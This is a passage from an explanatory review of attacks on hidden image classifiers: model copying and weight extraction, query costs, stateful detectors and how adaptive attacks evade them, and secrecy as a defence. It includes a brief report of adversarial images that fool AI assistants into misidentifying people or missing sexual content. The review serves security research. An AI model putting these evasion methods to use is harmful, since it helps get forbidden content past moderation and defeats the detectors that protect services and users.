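Training a network from scratch therefore hides its identity but doesn't prevent someone from copying its behaviour. Hiding the architecture also made little difference. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copy agreed with the target more often than a ResNet-34 copy did (82.5% against 78.7%), even though the target was a ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the architecture of the copy should suit the attacker's collected images rather than match the target.

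These agreement rates are weaker evidence about adversarial examples than they seem. After 45,000 queries, a ResNet-34 copy reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its mistakes. Any accurate network would share most of the correct answers, even with a different decision boundary. Oliynyk and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement, but not how often adversarial examples made on the copies fooled the target.

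Specialised classifiers appear harder to copy. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tried to copy a network that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They made 5,000 label-only queries using frames from public ultrasound videos. The copies agreed with the original on 66% to 80% of test images, depending on the method. The most accurate copy was right 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the original.

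Raj and colleagues also tested three defences that distort a model's outputs to make copies less accurate. None worked consistently against all the copying methods, and when one did reduce the copy's accuracy, it usually reduced the original's too. *D-ADD* (2025) presents an add-on for services that return either labels or scores, and reports strong protection with little overhead. *DivQAT* (2025) trains the network to resist copying, but considers only attackers who see every score.

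### Recovering the exact weights

A copy that behaves similarly does not reveal the target's weights. Recovering those from labels is possible for small networks, but it takes far more work than making such a copy.

The method works for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. The decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker collects many of these bends, works out which belong to the same neuron, and calculates that neuron's weights from the positions of the bends. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

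*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced a version whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this always holds, because some neurons are almost always switched on and finding inputs that switch them off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers.

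In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers. The networks classified handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of random inputs.

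The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 5.3 billion queries would take more than five years and 106 billion more than a century. The smaller networks have only about 13,500 weights and biases, whereas a ResNet-34 has about 21 million. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit inputs of any size and precision, which ordinary image files do not allow.

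Other work from 2026 relaxes some of these limits. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker can work out the architecture of a small convolutional network while extracting its weights. Each neuron in a convolutional layer is connected to only a small patch of the layer's input, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch is the size of the layer's filters, and the distance between neighbouring patches is how far the filter moves at each step. The method recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from scores and from labels alone. The networks in the label-only tests had two convolutional layers and were about the size of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a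 method that cuts computing time by several orders of magnitude, again for fully connected networks and a version of LeNet-5.

No published label-only attack comes close to recovering the exact weights of a full-size photograph classifier, so a company that trains its own classifier can expect to keep the weights secret from someone who sees only its labels. But an attacker who only needs a substitute can train an approximate copy with a few thousand queries.

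## Why hiding works only if queries are limited or watched

Hiding a classifier's outputs or preprocessing forces an attacker to send more queries, which protects the classifier only if the extra queries are a burden to the attacker. Withholding scores from an attacker who would otherwise use Square Attack adds about 500 queries per photograph. On Google's image-labelling service, these would take 17 seconds and cost at most 75 cents.

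### Time and money

Google Cloud still limits most requests to its Vision API to 1,800 a minute, the figure that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cited in 2019. According to its price list, it charges for each feature applied to an image, such as labelling, and gives the first 1,000 units a month free. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) quoted a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and GetApp's current listing, *vision ai*, still gives $1.50 as the starting price.

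The table applies these figures to three query counts. The last column shows a much stricter limit for comparison.

| Queries | Time at 1,800 a minute | Price, after 1,000 free | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 seconds | $0 | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 5.6 minutes | $13.50 | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 56 minutes | $148.50 | 2.7 years |

An attack runs more slowly if the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next query. If a reply takes 0.2 seconds, 10,000 queries sent one after another take 33 minutes, although the attacker can work on several photographs at once.

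Price was a bigger obstacle when attacks needed more queries. The original Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million, which would cost about $1,800 per photograph, whereas RayS needs an average of 574, which fits within a month's free allowance. Even at the higher price of $4.50 per 1,000, which Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists for a related image-matching service, 10,000 queries would cost only about $40.

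A limit of 100 queries a day would slow an attacker, but it would also make the service impractical for a shop that wants to label 10,000 product photographs. An attacker with 100 accounts could send 10,000 queries a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open multiple accounts.

### When some queries cost more than others

Counting all queries alike can mislead. Suppose a social network uses a classifier to block forbidden pictures. Uploading a permitted photograph costs the user almost nothing, but each picture that the filter labels as forbidden may count as a violation, and repeated violations can lead to throttling or suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in a blocked class, whatever the picture really shows. They measure an attack's cost as

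cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

The attacks were untargeted and ran against an ImageNet ResNet-50, with each photograph's original class counting as the blocked one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack used to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

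| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. For HopSkipJump the share was about half, because its probes fall on both sides of the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks would do even worse by this measure, because they usually start from the original picture and stay in its class until they succeed.

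Suppose a new account costs an attacker $1 and lasts for seven violations. HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would use up 137 accounts, costing $137. The attack's 1,752 queries would cost $2.63 at Google's price for labelling. Penalties can therefore cost an attacker far more than fees, but they are practical only where honest users rarely trigger them. A company that sells a filter for forbidden pictures expects its customers to send such pictures, so it cannot punish them for it.

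### How the ranking of attacks changes

The ordinary attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries as by total queries. The order changes when researchers redesign an attack to avoid flagged queries. The Opt Attack uses nearly all its queries to measure distances to the boundary. A binary search over 10,000 positions takes about 13 queries, and about half of them are flagged. Checking the positions one by one from the permitted side can take thousands of queries, but only the last is flagged.

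With this change, the Opt Attack, previously the least efficient in the ℓ2 comparison, needed 686 flagged queries instead of 4,975. HopSkipJump, previously the most efficient, needed 953. But the Opt Attack also made roughly 1.7 million unflagged queries, about 350 times as many as before. It would be cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query cost over 6,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated a ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000 from the rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023, so either attack could be cheaper.

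A similar change to RayS had a much smaller side effect. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on 200 images against a commercial detector of sexual content, aiming for a noticeable median change of 32 brightness levels. The ordinary version made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned version made 311, with 79 flagged. If an account lasts for seven violations, the attacker needs 25 accounts for the ordinary version and 12 for the redesigned one. These figures may overstate the obstacle, because Facebook's published penalty for seven violations was only a one-day restriction.

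Counting only flagged queries is also misleading. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack that makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If each account lasts for ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account after every 2,400 posts, Twitter's daily limit, the unflagged queries use up about 400.

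They therefore give each unflagged query a weight of 1 and let the weight of a flagged query take any value. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that four unmodified attacks reached on one ImageNet network. CGBA, like SurFree, searches along semicircles. The total budget differs between columns, so only distances in the same column are comparable.

| Attack | Flagged query costs 2 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
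|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 1.21 | 2.22 | 9.97 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 4.66 | 23.72 |
| GeoDA | 2.80 | 4.02 | 10.80 |
| SurFree | 4.09 | 5.21 | 17.49 |

HopSkipJump falls from second place to last as the penalty for flagged queries rises. Salmani and colleagues also modified the attacks to favour queries more likely to pass the filter. At a penalty of 1,000, this reduced HopSkipJump's distance from 23.72 to 12.28. A defender who tests only unmodified attacks will therefore overestimate how much protection the penalties give.

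### Recognising an attack from its queries

A service that labels any photograph has no blocked class, so it cannot look for flagged queries. It can look for queries that resemble one another, since most attacks send many slightly altered copies of the same picture. This is called stateful detection, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such detector for adversarial examples. It works as follows:

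1. **Store a compact record of each query.** A neural network called an encoder turns the image into 256 numbers, which the service keeps for each account.
2. **Compare each new query with the record.** The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
3. **Act if the average is below a threshold.** The service can cancel the account, at once or after a delay.

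Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained the encoder to give similar numbers to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies of a picture, because such changes can greatly increase the plain ℓ2 distance. The records are also cheap to keep. If a customer sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the records would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost about 14 cents a month to store at Google's 2019 price.

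The detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average to make a targeted adversarial example and triggered 288 alarms. A label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. Both attacks triggered an alarm about once every 51 queries. That is close to the highest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison and starts a new record after each alarm.

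The best adapted attack they found still caused 97 alarms. They estimated that avoiding every alarm on a single account would take more than a year if the service kept records for 100 hours. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, an attack that avoided every alarm would cost about $1,500 in query fees, compared with $20 if there were no detector.

### From single matches to chains of queries

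An attacker can divide an attack among several accounts, so Blacklight compares each query with those of all users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Blacklight processes an ImageNet picture. Blacklight rounds the pixel values into bins 50 brightness levels wide and slides a window of 50 values across the result. It turns each window into a hash, a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes, and keeps 50 hashes. Two pictures that share many hashes are probably near-copies.

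If two queries differ by half a level per value on average, about 1% of the values cross into another bin. A window of 50 values then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of staying the same. If the average difference is two levels, 4% of the values cross, and the chance falls to 13%. Blacklight is therefore good at matching queries that differ very slightly but becomes less reliable as the differences grow. A later detector, PIHA, smooths the picture and records its coarse texture instead.

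*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that looks at chains of queries instead of single matches. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different, then adds up the similarities of the links in each connected group. A chain of 100 queries with a similarity of 0.3 between neighbours has 99 links and scores 29.7, while a pair of identical pictures scores 1. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network checks whether their pattern of links looks like an attack.

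Li and colleagues hid attack queries among ordinary ones, at a rate of one in every hundred queries. The table shows the share of attack queries that each detector caught on ImageNet.

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | Provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| QEBA | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| SurFree | 5% | 6% | 99% |

Across six attacks and four image collections, provenance analysis caught 96% of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary ones. Blacklight caught 71% with a false alarm rate of 0.77%, and PIHA caught 77% with a rate of 0.17%. However, a detector that catches few queries may still stop an attack if it rejects the ones the attack depends on. Li and colleagues say Blacklight and PIHA stopped all the unmodified attacks.

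Attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated several of these systems. In tests by Li and colleagues, adaptive attacks had average success rates of 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but only 4% against provenance analysis.

### False alarms on similar innocent images

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem for a busy service. If a service receives ten million ordinary queries a day, a rate of 0.04% means 4,000 false alarms. If only 100 attack queries arrive that day, nearly all the alarms are false, and cancelling an account after each one would mostly punish honest customers.

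False alarm rates are also much higher when honest customers send similar pictures. Li and colleagues treated each frame of 100 videos of people's faces as a query. Blacklight raised false alarms on 31.68% of the frames and PIHA on 23.66%, compared with 0.23% for provenance analysis.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* presents a detector that uses the classifier's scores to tell attacks from innocent sequences of similar queries. It collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, then tracks the score of the first query's label through each group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Stills from a fixed camera are also similar to each other, but their scores should vary without such a trend. A statistical test checks whether each score is related to the ones before it. The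 service can run this test even if it hides the scores from its users.

The researchers tested four types of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each type and 50 queries per sequence. They tuned one version of Blacklight to be as accurate as possible over all the sequences. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences caused an alarm.

| Detector | Attacks | Camera stills | Noisy copies of a picture | Unrelated photographs |
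|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 | 96 | 76 | 18 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity and scores | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss more than half of the attacks. The new detector avoided this trade-off, but it did slightly worse when the researchers mixed attack queries with ordinary ones. In that test, it caught nearly all the ImageNet attack queries, with an average false alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for default Blacklight. The researchers had shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any natural drift in the scores. If a camera filmed a sunset or an approaching car, the scores might drift and cause more false alarms.

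Results for the same detector also vary between studies. With default settings, Blacklight detected 83% of the Boundary Attack's ImageNet queries in the 2026 mixed test, but only 3% in Li and colleagues' test. The 2026 test used only the first 50 queries of each attack, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 50,000. It is unclear whether this explains the difference.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

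Hooda and colleagues proved that a detector based on similarity cannot freely choose both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Let δ be the random change that an attacker adds to a picture, M the average distance between two innocent pictures, and f the false alarm rate. The detector compares records instead of the pictures themselves, so let K_U and K_L be the largest and smallest factors by which recording stretches a distance. Then

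detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − f))

The right-hand side is the probability that the attacker's change is shorter than a certain length. A higher threshold lets the detector match queries that are farther apart, but it also makes the detector match more pairs of innocent pictures. Limiting false alarms therefore limits the threshold, and changes that are too long escape detection. If M is 100 and recording preserves all distances, the detector can catch changes no longer than 100 without false alarms, or no longer than 200 with a false alarm rate of 50%.

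This bound is loose in practice. On an ImageNet picture, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels) has a length of only 3.9, far less than the usual distance between two unrelated photographs. The theorem therefore does not rule out a detector that catches nearly all such queries with few false alarms.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds. They measured most of the false alarm rates on random samples of a million images from each of two collections. Detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms. On ImageNet, both detectors did worse once the noise in the queries exceeded a standard deviation of 0.01. But more noise gave the attacker a less accurate estimate of the gradient, so avoiding detection this way made the attack less effective.

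### Attacks that finish early

A detector also needs enough queries to recognise a pattern. Provenance analysis raised its first alarm after about 20 queries on average, and the detector that uses scores needed up to 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. These numbers are far below the thousands of queries that HopSkipJump may need, but DPAttack often succeeds within 50. None of these tests included DPAttack, but Li and colleagues found that some attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within ten queries, before their detector could respond. A transfer attack may send only the finished image, so a stateful detector has no sequence to recognise.

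## Secrecy as a defence: the argument and the objections

Every defence keeps something from the attacker, even if only a password. Critics of hidden classifiers often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern definition: a cryptosystem's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

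A company can keep its design private and still follow the principle, as long as the system would stay secure if the design leaked.

A secret key is a short random value that the defender can change at will. A secret design is the way the system works, such as the steps of a cipher. A withheld output is something the system computes for each input but does not show, such as the scores it uses to choose a label.

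Keys have two advantages over other secrets. The defender can replace a leaked key almost at once, and can calculate how much work it would take to guess one. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years to try half of them. The calculation assumes that no attack is better than guessing, and cryptographers gain confidence in this assumption by publishing the algorithm and letting others attack it.

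Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They accept that a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each query meets these conditions, even if the attacker knows its distribution. But an attacker can find a fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so a defender may not rely on keeping that vector secret.

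### What a classifier's secrets resemble

A network's weights resemble a cryptographic key in some ways. They have far too many possible values to guess, and no published label-only attack recovers them exactly from a full-size photograph classifier. But replacing them requires retraining, and the same adversarial examples may work on the new network. The number of possible values also doesn't measure how hard the classifier is to attack, because an attacker can find an adversarial example without knowing any of the weights.

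The architecture is a secret design, usually chosen from a short list. If an attacker can name 1,000 plausible public networks, the choice between them holds about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), far fewer than a 128-bit cryptographic key. Fingerprinting can often identify the network with a few hundred ordinary photographs.

When a defender withholds a classifier's scores, there is no single secret to leak or replace, because the classifier computes new scores for every image. The defender can measure how many extra queries known attacks need without the scores, but that number falls whenever someone invents an attack that needs fewer queries.

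| Secret | Replaceable after a leak? | Calculable strength? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Yes, almost at once | Yes, from the number of possible keys |
| Weights | By retraining, but old adversarial examples may still work | No |
| Architecture | By training a different network | Only as a number of candidates, usually small |
| Scores | Nothing to replace | Only against known attacks |

Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a real key. One version of the defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) divides each image into small blocks and shuffles the pixel values within every block in the same secret order. The network trains on shuffled images, so it works well only with the right key. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number of possible keys for this kind of shuffling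 as n!, where n is the number of items in a block. A 4 × 4 colour block has 48 values, so there are about 10⁶¹ possible keys, equivalent to a key length of about 203 bits.

On ImageNet, attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 succeeded less than 7% of the time against the block-wise defence. But the tests assumed that the attacker never sees an output made with the correct key, and a label-only service that applies the key itself returns such an output to every customer. Shuffling does not change the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between two images, and HopSkipJump's random probes treat all pixel values alike, so shuffling alone should not slow the attack. The 203 bits measure how hard the key is to guess, and a decision-based attack does not need to guess it.

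Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, assume conditions closer to those of a real service. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's output for any input, but does not have the key.

### Limited access and simple methods

The argument for secrecy starts from the limits on real attackers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model in only 4.1% of cases. The share open to attack rose to 34.6% if attackers did not need to obtain the model.

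The table shows how many queries the respondents' systems allowed outsiders to make. The last column counts attack papers from an earlier overview by the number of queries their attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents | Attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

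The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour. Yet about two-thirds of the respondents who reported allowing queries allowed at least 100, and DPAttack often needs no more than 50. The survey also covered AI of all kinds and relied on volunteers, so the shares for image classifiers may differ.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not made adversarial examples a priority. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been unsure about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike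 anything in the training data, and others used decades-old tricks.

Other reviews broadly agree. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than others, although *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

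This evidence is limited because a successful attack may go unnoticed or unreported. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Decision-based attacks do not need the target's gradients in any case.

Simple image changes also weaken the case for hiding, because an attacker can try them without any of the hidden information. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, applied seven basic changes, such as blurring and altering colours, to images that three commercial moderation services had flagged. They used no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of the services. One fixed colour change got 6%, 8% and 44% of the flagged images past the three services. The change was obvious, so these were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but people could still recognise the content.

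Subtle changes matter more when a person will look at the image. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, concede that cruder methods often suffice, but note that people now ask AI assistants to check photographs and compare products. If the change is invisible, the user has no sign that the assistant has perceived something different. Because these uses are new, the absence of past incidents is weak evidence about their risk.

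### Whether raising the cost is enough

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence only needs to "raise the bar". They see value even in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes the aim of any security measure as raising the attacker's cost as much as possible at the lowest cost to the defender. Withholding scores adds almost nothing to a company's running costs.

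Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reject one version of this argument. They say a classifier is no more robust if making an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Their point applies most clearly to computing time on the attacker's own machine. The defender has more control over queries to a service, and can charge for them, limit them or monitor them for signs of an attack.

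Even so, a small extra cost deters few people. Suppose an attack costs c and hiding adds h. Hiding then deters only attackers who expect to gain more than c but less than c + h, since everyone else either would not have tried or will continue anyway. For someone who would otherwise use Square Attack, withholding scores adds at most 75 cents in fees, so the fees alone deter only people whose expected gain exceeds the original cost of the attack by less than 75 cents.

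Cryptographic keys work differently, because each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. Adding 20 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a million. Withholding scores multiplies the number of queries by about eight, which is equivalent to adding three bits, and a service can do it only once.

Reusing a successful image lowers the cost further. If finding the image takes 10,000 queries and $13.50, and the attacker uploads it 1,000 times, each use costs just over a cent. Reuse helps someone spreading one forbidden picture from many accounts, at least until the service notices and blocks copies, but not a fraudster who needs a different document each time.

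But attacks take human effort as well as query fees. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the team in third place used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Secrecy could therefore deter more people than one would expect from the fees alone, if it forces them to spend time working out how a system behaves.

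### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a model secret helps defend it only while the secret holds. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) say in *Post-breach Recovery* that, for a valuable private model, a server breach is often only a matter of time. Whoever steals the model can then compute its gradients directly. Training a replacement may not help, because adversarial examples made on the stolen model may transfer to the new one. It can also be impractical because data can be slow to collect. One set of 10,015 skin images took 20 years to assemble.

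Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo to make a leaked model replaceable:

1. The owner trains several versions of the classifier. Each learns from the original data plus a different hidden set of computer-generated images, which shifts its decision boundaries slightly.
2. After a leak, the owner retires the stolen version and switches to another.
3. A filter compares how each incoming image behaves on the stolen and current versions. An adversarial example made on the stolen version tends to fit it too closely, so the filter can recognise it.

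In tests ranging from face recognition to cancer classification, Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks. Attacks designed to defeat it typically lowered that number by less than one. Existing methods for training sets of models that resist each other's adversarial examples could not reliably survive even one leak. Neo thus makes the weights more like a key that the owner can replace after a leak, but only a limited number of times.

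Shan and colleagues assume that nobody can easily obtain a very similar model elsewhere. Many companies do not meet that condition. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and trained them further, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models.

Zhang and colleagues show that public models can help attackers fool systems whose owners disclose neither weights nor architecture. They used a basic gradient method to make adversarial images on several public CLIP models, then sent the images to leading AI assistants. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These assistants also generate text, so the rates do not apply directly to ordinary classifiers.

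### Testing with full access

Secrecy can also mislead the people who build a classifier. A company that tested an undefended ResNet-50 only with HopSkipJump might have concluded that the network was fairly safe, but DPAttack later fooled it far more often with a hundredth of the queries. A gradient attack would have revealed that the network was weak all along.

The standard advice is to test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it, even if its owner will keep it secret. Carlini and colleagues call this the guiding principle and cite Kerckhoffs. They argue that a defence that withstands attackers with full access will also withstand those with limited access, but that the reverse doesn't hold. Athalye and colleagues set a lower minimum, saying that a convincing test should let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model.

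Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine defences that a leading conference accepted in 2018. One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered a stronger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by searching for changes to the image that worked across many random resizings.

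Full access does not guarantee a good test, and testers who have it should still run label-only attacks to check for gradient masking.

Some researchers think that testing the classifier alone leaves out too much. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that defences have done little for practical security because real deployments often violate their assumptions. Testing only the classifier also leaves out, for example, preprocessing that the attacker doesn't know about. Sitawarin and colleagues found that neither more queries nor careful tuning made up for not knowing the preprocessing.

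A system may contain much more than a neural network, as Facebook's spam detection does. Apruzzese and colleagues report that its first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and that few items reach the deep-learning layer at the end. The final decision combines several layers and takes time to appear. An attacker has to get past all the layers, so testing the neural network alone would overstate the danger.

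Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the right test depends on its purpose. A company that wants to stop spammers who cannot obtain its model needs a different test from one that wants to know the worst a self-driving car's vision system could do. A system-level test can show whether an attack would work now, but a company also needs a full-access test to know how much protection would remain if its secrets leaked or attacks improved.

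### What honest users lose

Withholding scores removes information that customers may need. Suppose a museum uses a service to label 10,000 photographs. The service mislabels 800, and the museum's staff have time to check 1,000. With scores, they can check the 1,000 least certain labels, which might include 500 of the mistakes. Without scores, a random 1,000 would include about 80. The security company in the phishing study similarly sent experts the pages its detector was unsure about.

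Hiding scores also prevents customers from setting their own threshold. A children's website might want to block a picture at the slightest suspicion, but a medical library would not. A compromise is to report broad bands, which let customers choose a threshold without giving attackers exact scores. One of the services that Alecci and colleagues tested reports five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

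Hiding the architecture makes outside audits less informative. Alecci and colleagues needed only the services' decisions to count how often a change got an image through. But they also wanted to know whether newer services, which use large general-purpose models, are more robust than older ones. Two of the three companies did not disclose enough to classify their systems, so the results cannot separate the effect of model type from other differences between the companies.

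Query limits affect auditors as well. The study used about 600,000 queries, which would take less than six hours at 1,800 a minute but more than 16 years at 100 a day. Auditors also send many altered copies of the same pictures, which is the pattern that stateful detection is designed to flag. A company could give approved auditors separate access, but it would then decide who examines its system.

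Secrecy also makes research harder to repeat. A company can change a hidden model without notice, so a second team may get different results without knowing why. Athalye and colleagues recommend releasing the code and the trained model so that others can test claims about a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed released their code, and that researchers struggle to find real systems they can test openly.

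### A fine-tuned public model behind a label-only service

Suppose a company downloads a public network, fine-tunes it on pictures of its own products and returns only labels. The company hides the scores, the fine-tuned weights and the name of the original network.

Hiding the name of the public network a company used gives little protection. If there are 20 plausible candidates, an attacker can make an adversarial image on each and test them all with 20 queries, since the returned label is enough to show whether an image worked. The company could switch to another public network after a leak, but the attacker would still be choosing from much the same list.

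The company's own training probably makes transfer attacks less reliable, but nobody can calculate how far additional training moves a network from its original. The company should assume that attackers have a close substitute. It would probably gain more from training against public models, as PubDef does, than from hiding the name.

### A private model that shows its scores

A hospital supplier might train its own network on private scans and return a score for every class. It could reasonably rely on keeping the weights secret, since nobody can download them and no known attack recovers them exactly through queries at this scale. If the weights were stolen in a break-in, Neo might let the supplier replace them.

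Keeping the weights private does not stop an attacker from using the scores. The supplier could withhold the scores too, but judging by the ImageNet results, this would add only about 500 queries to an untargeted attack, and doctors would lose a warning that a result was uncertain. Withholding scores therefore looks like a poor choice if the main worry is an untargeted attack. The supplier has a better reason to do so if an attacker would need one particular wrong diagnosis, because targeted attacks that use only labels still fail often. In either case, requiring customers to identify themselves would make it easier to limit queries.

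### A classifier inside the attacker's own device

Phones that recognise their owner's face and cars that read road signs both contain classifiers. Debenedetti and colleagues note that decision-based attacks can work on such devices even when special hardware protects the model. The attacker pays no per-query fee and needs no account. A device that processes 30 images a second could answer 10,000 queries in under six minutes, and the manufacturer might never find out.

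Kerckhoffs's warning about the enemy stealing the system applies almost literally here, because an attacker can buy a device. If every device contains the same weights, extracting them from one exposes all the others. Shan and colleagues list side channels, which reveal information through a processor's physical behaviour or memory use, as one way to steal a model. To replace the weights, the manufacturer must update every device, and attackers can then start again on the new version.

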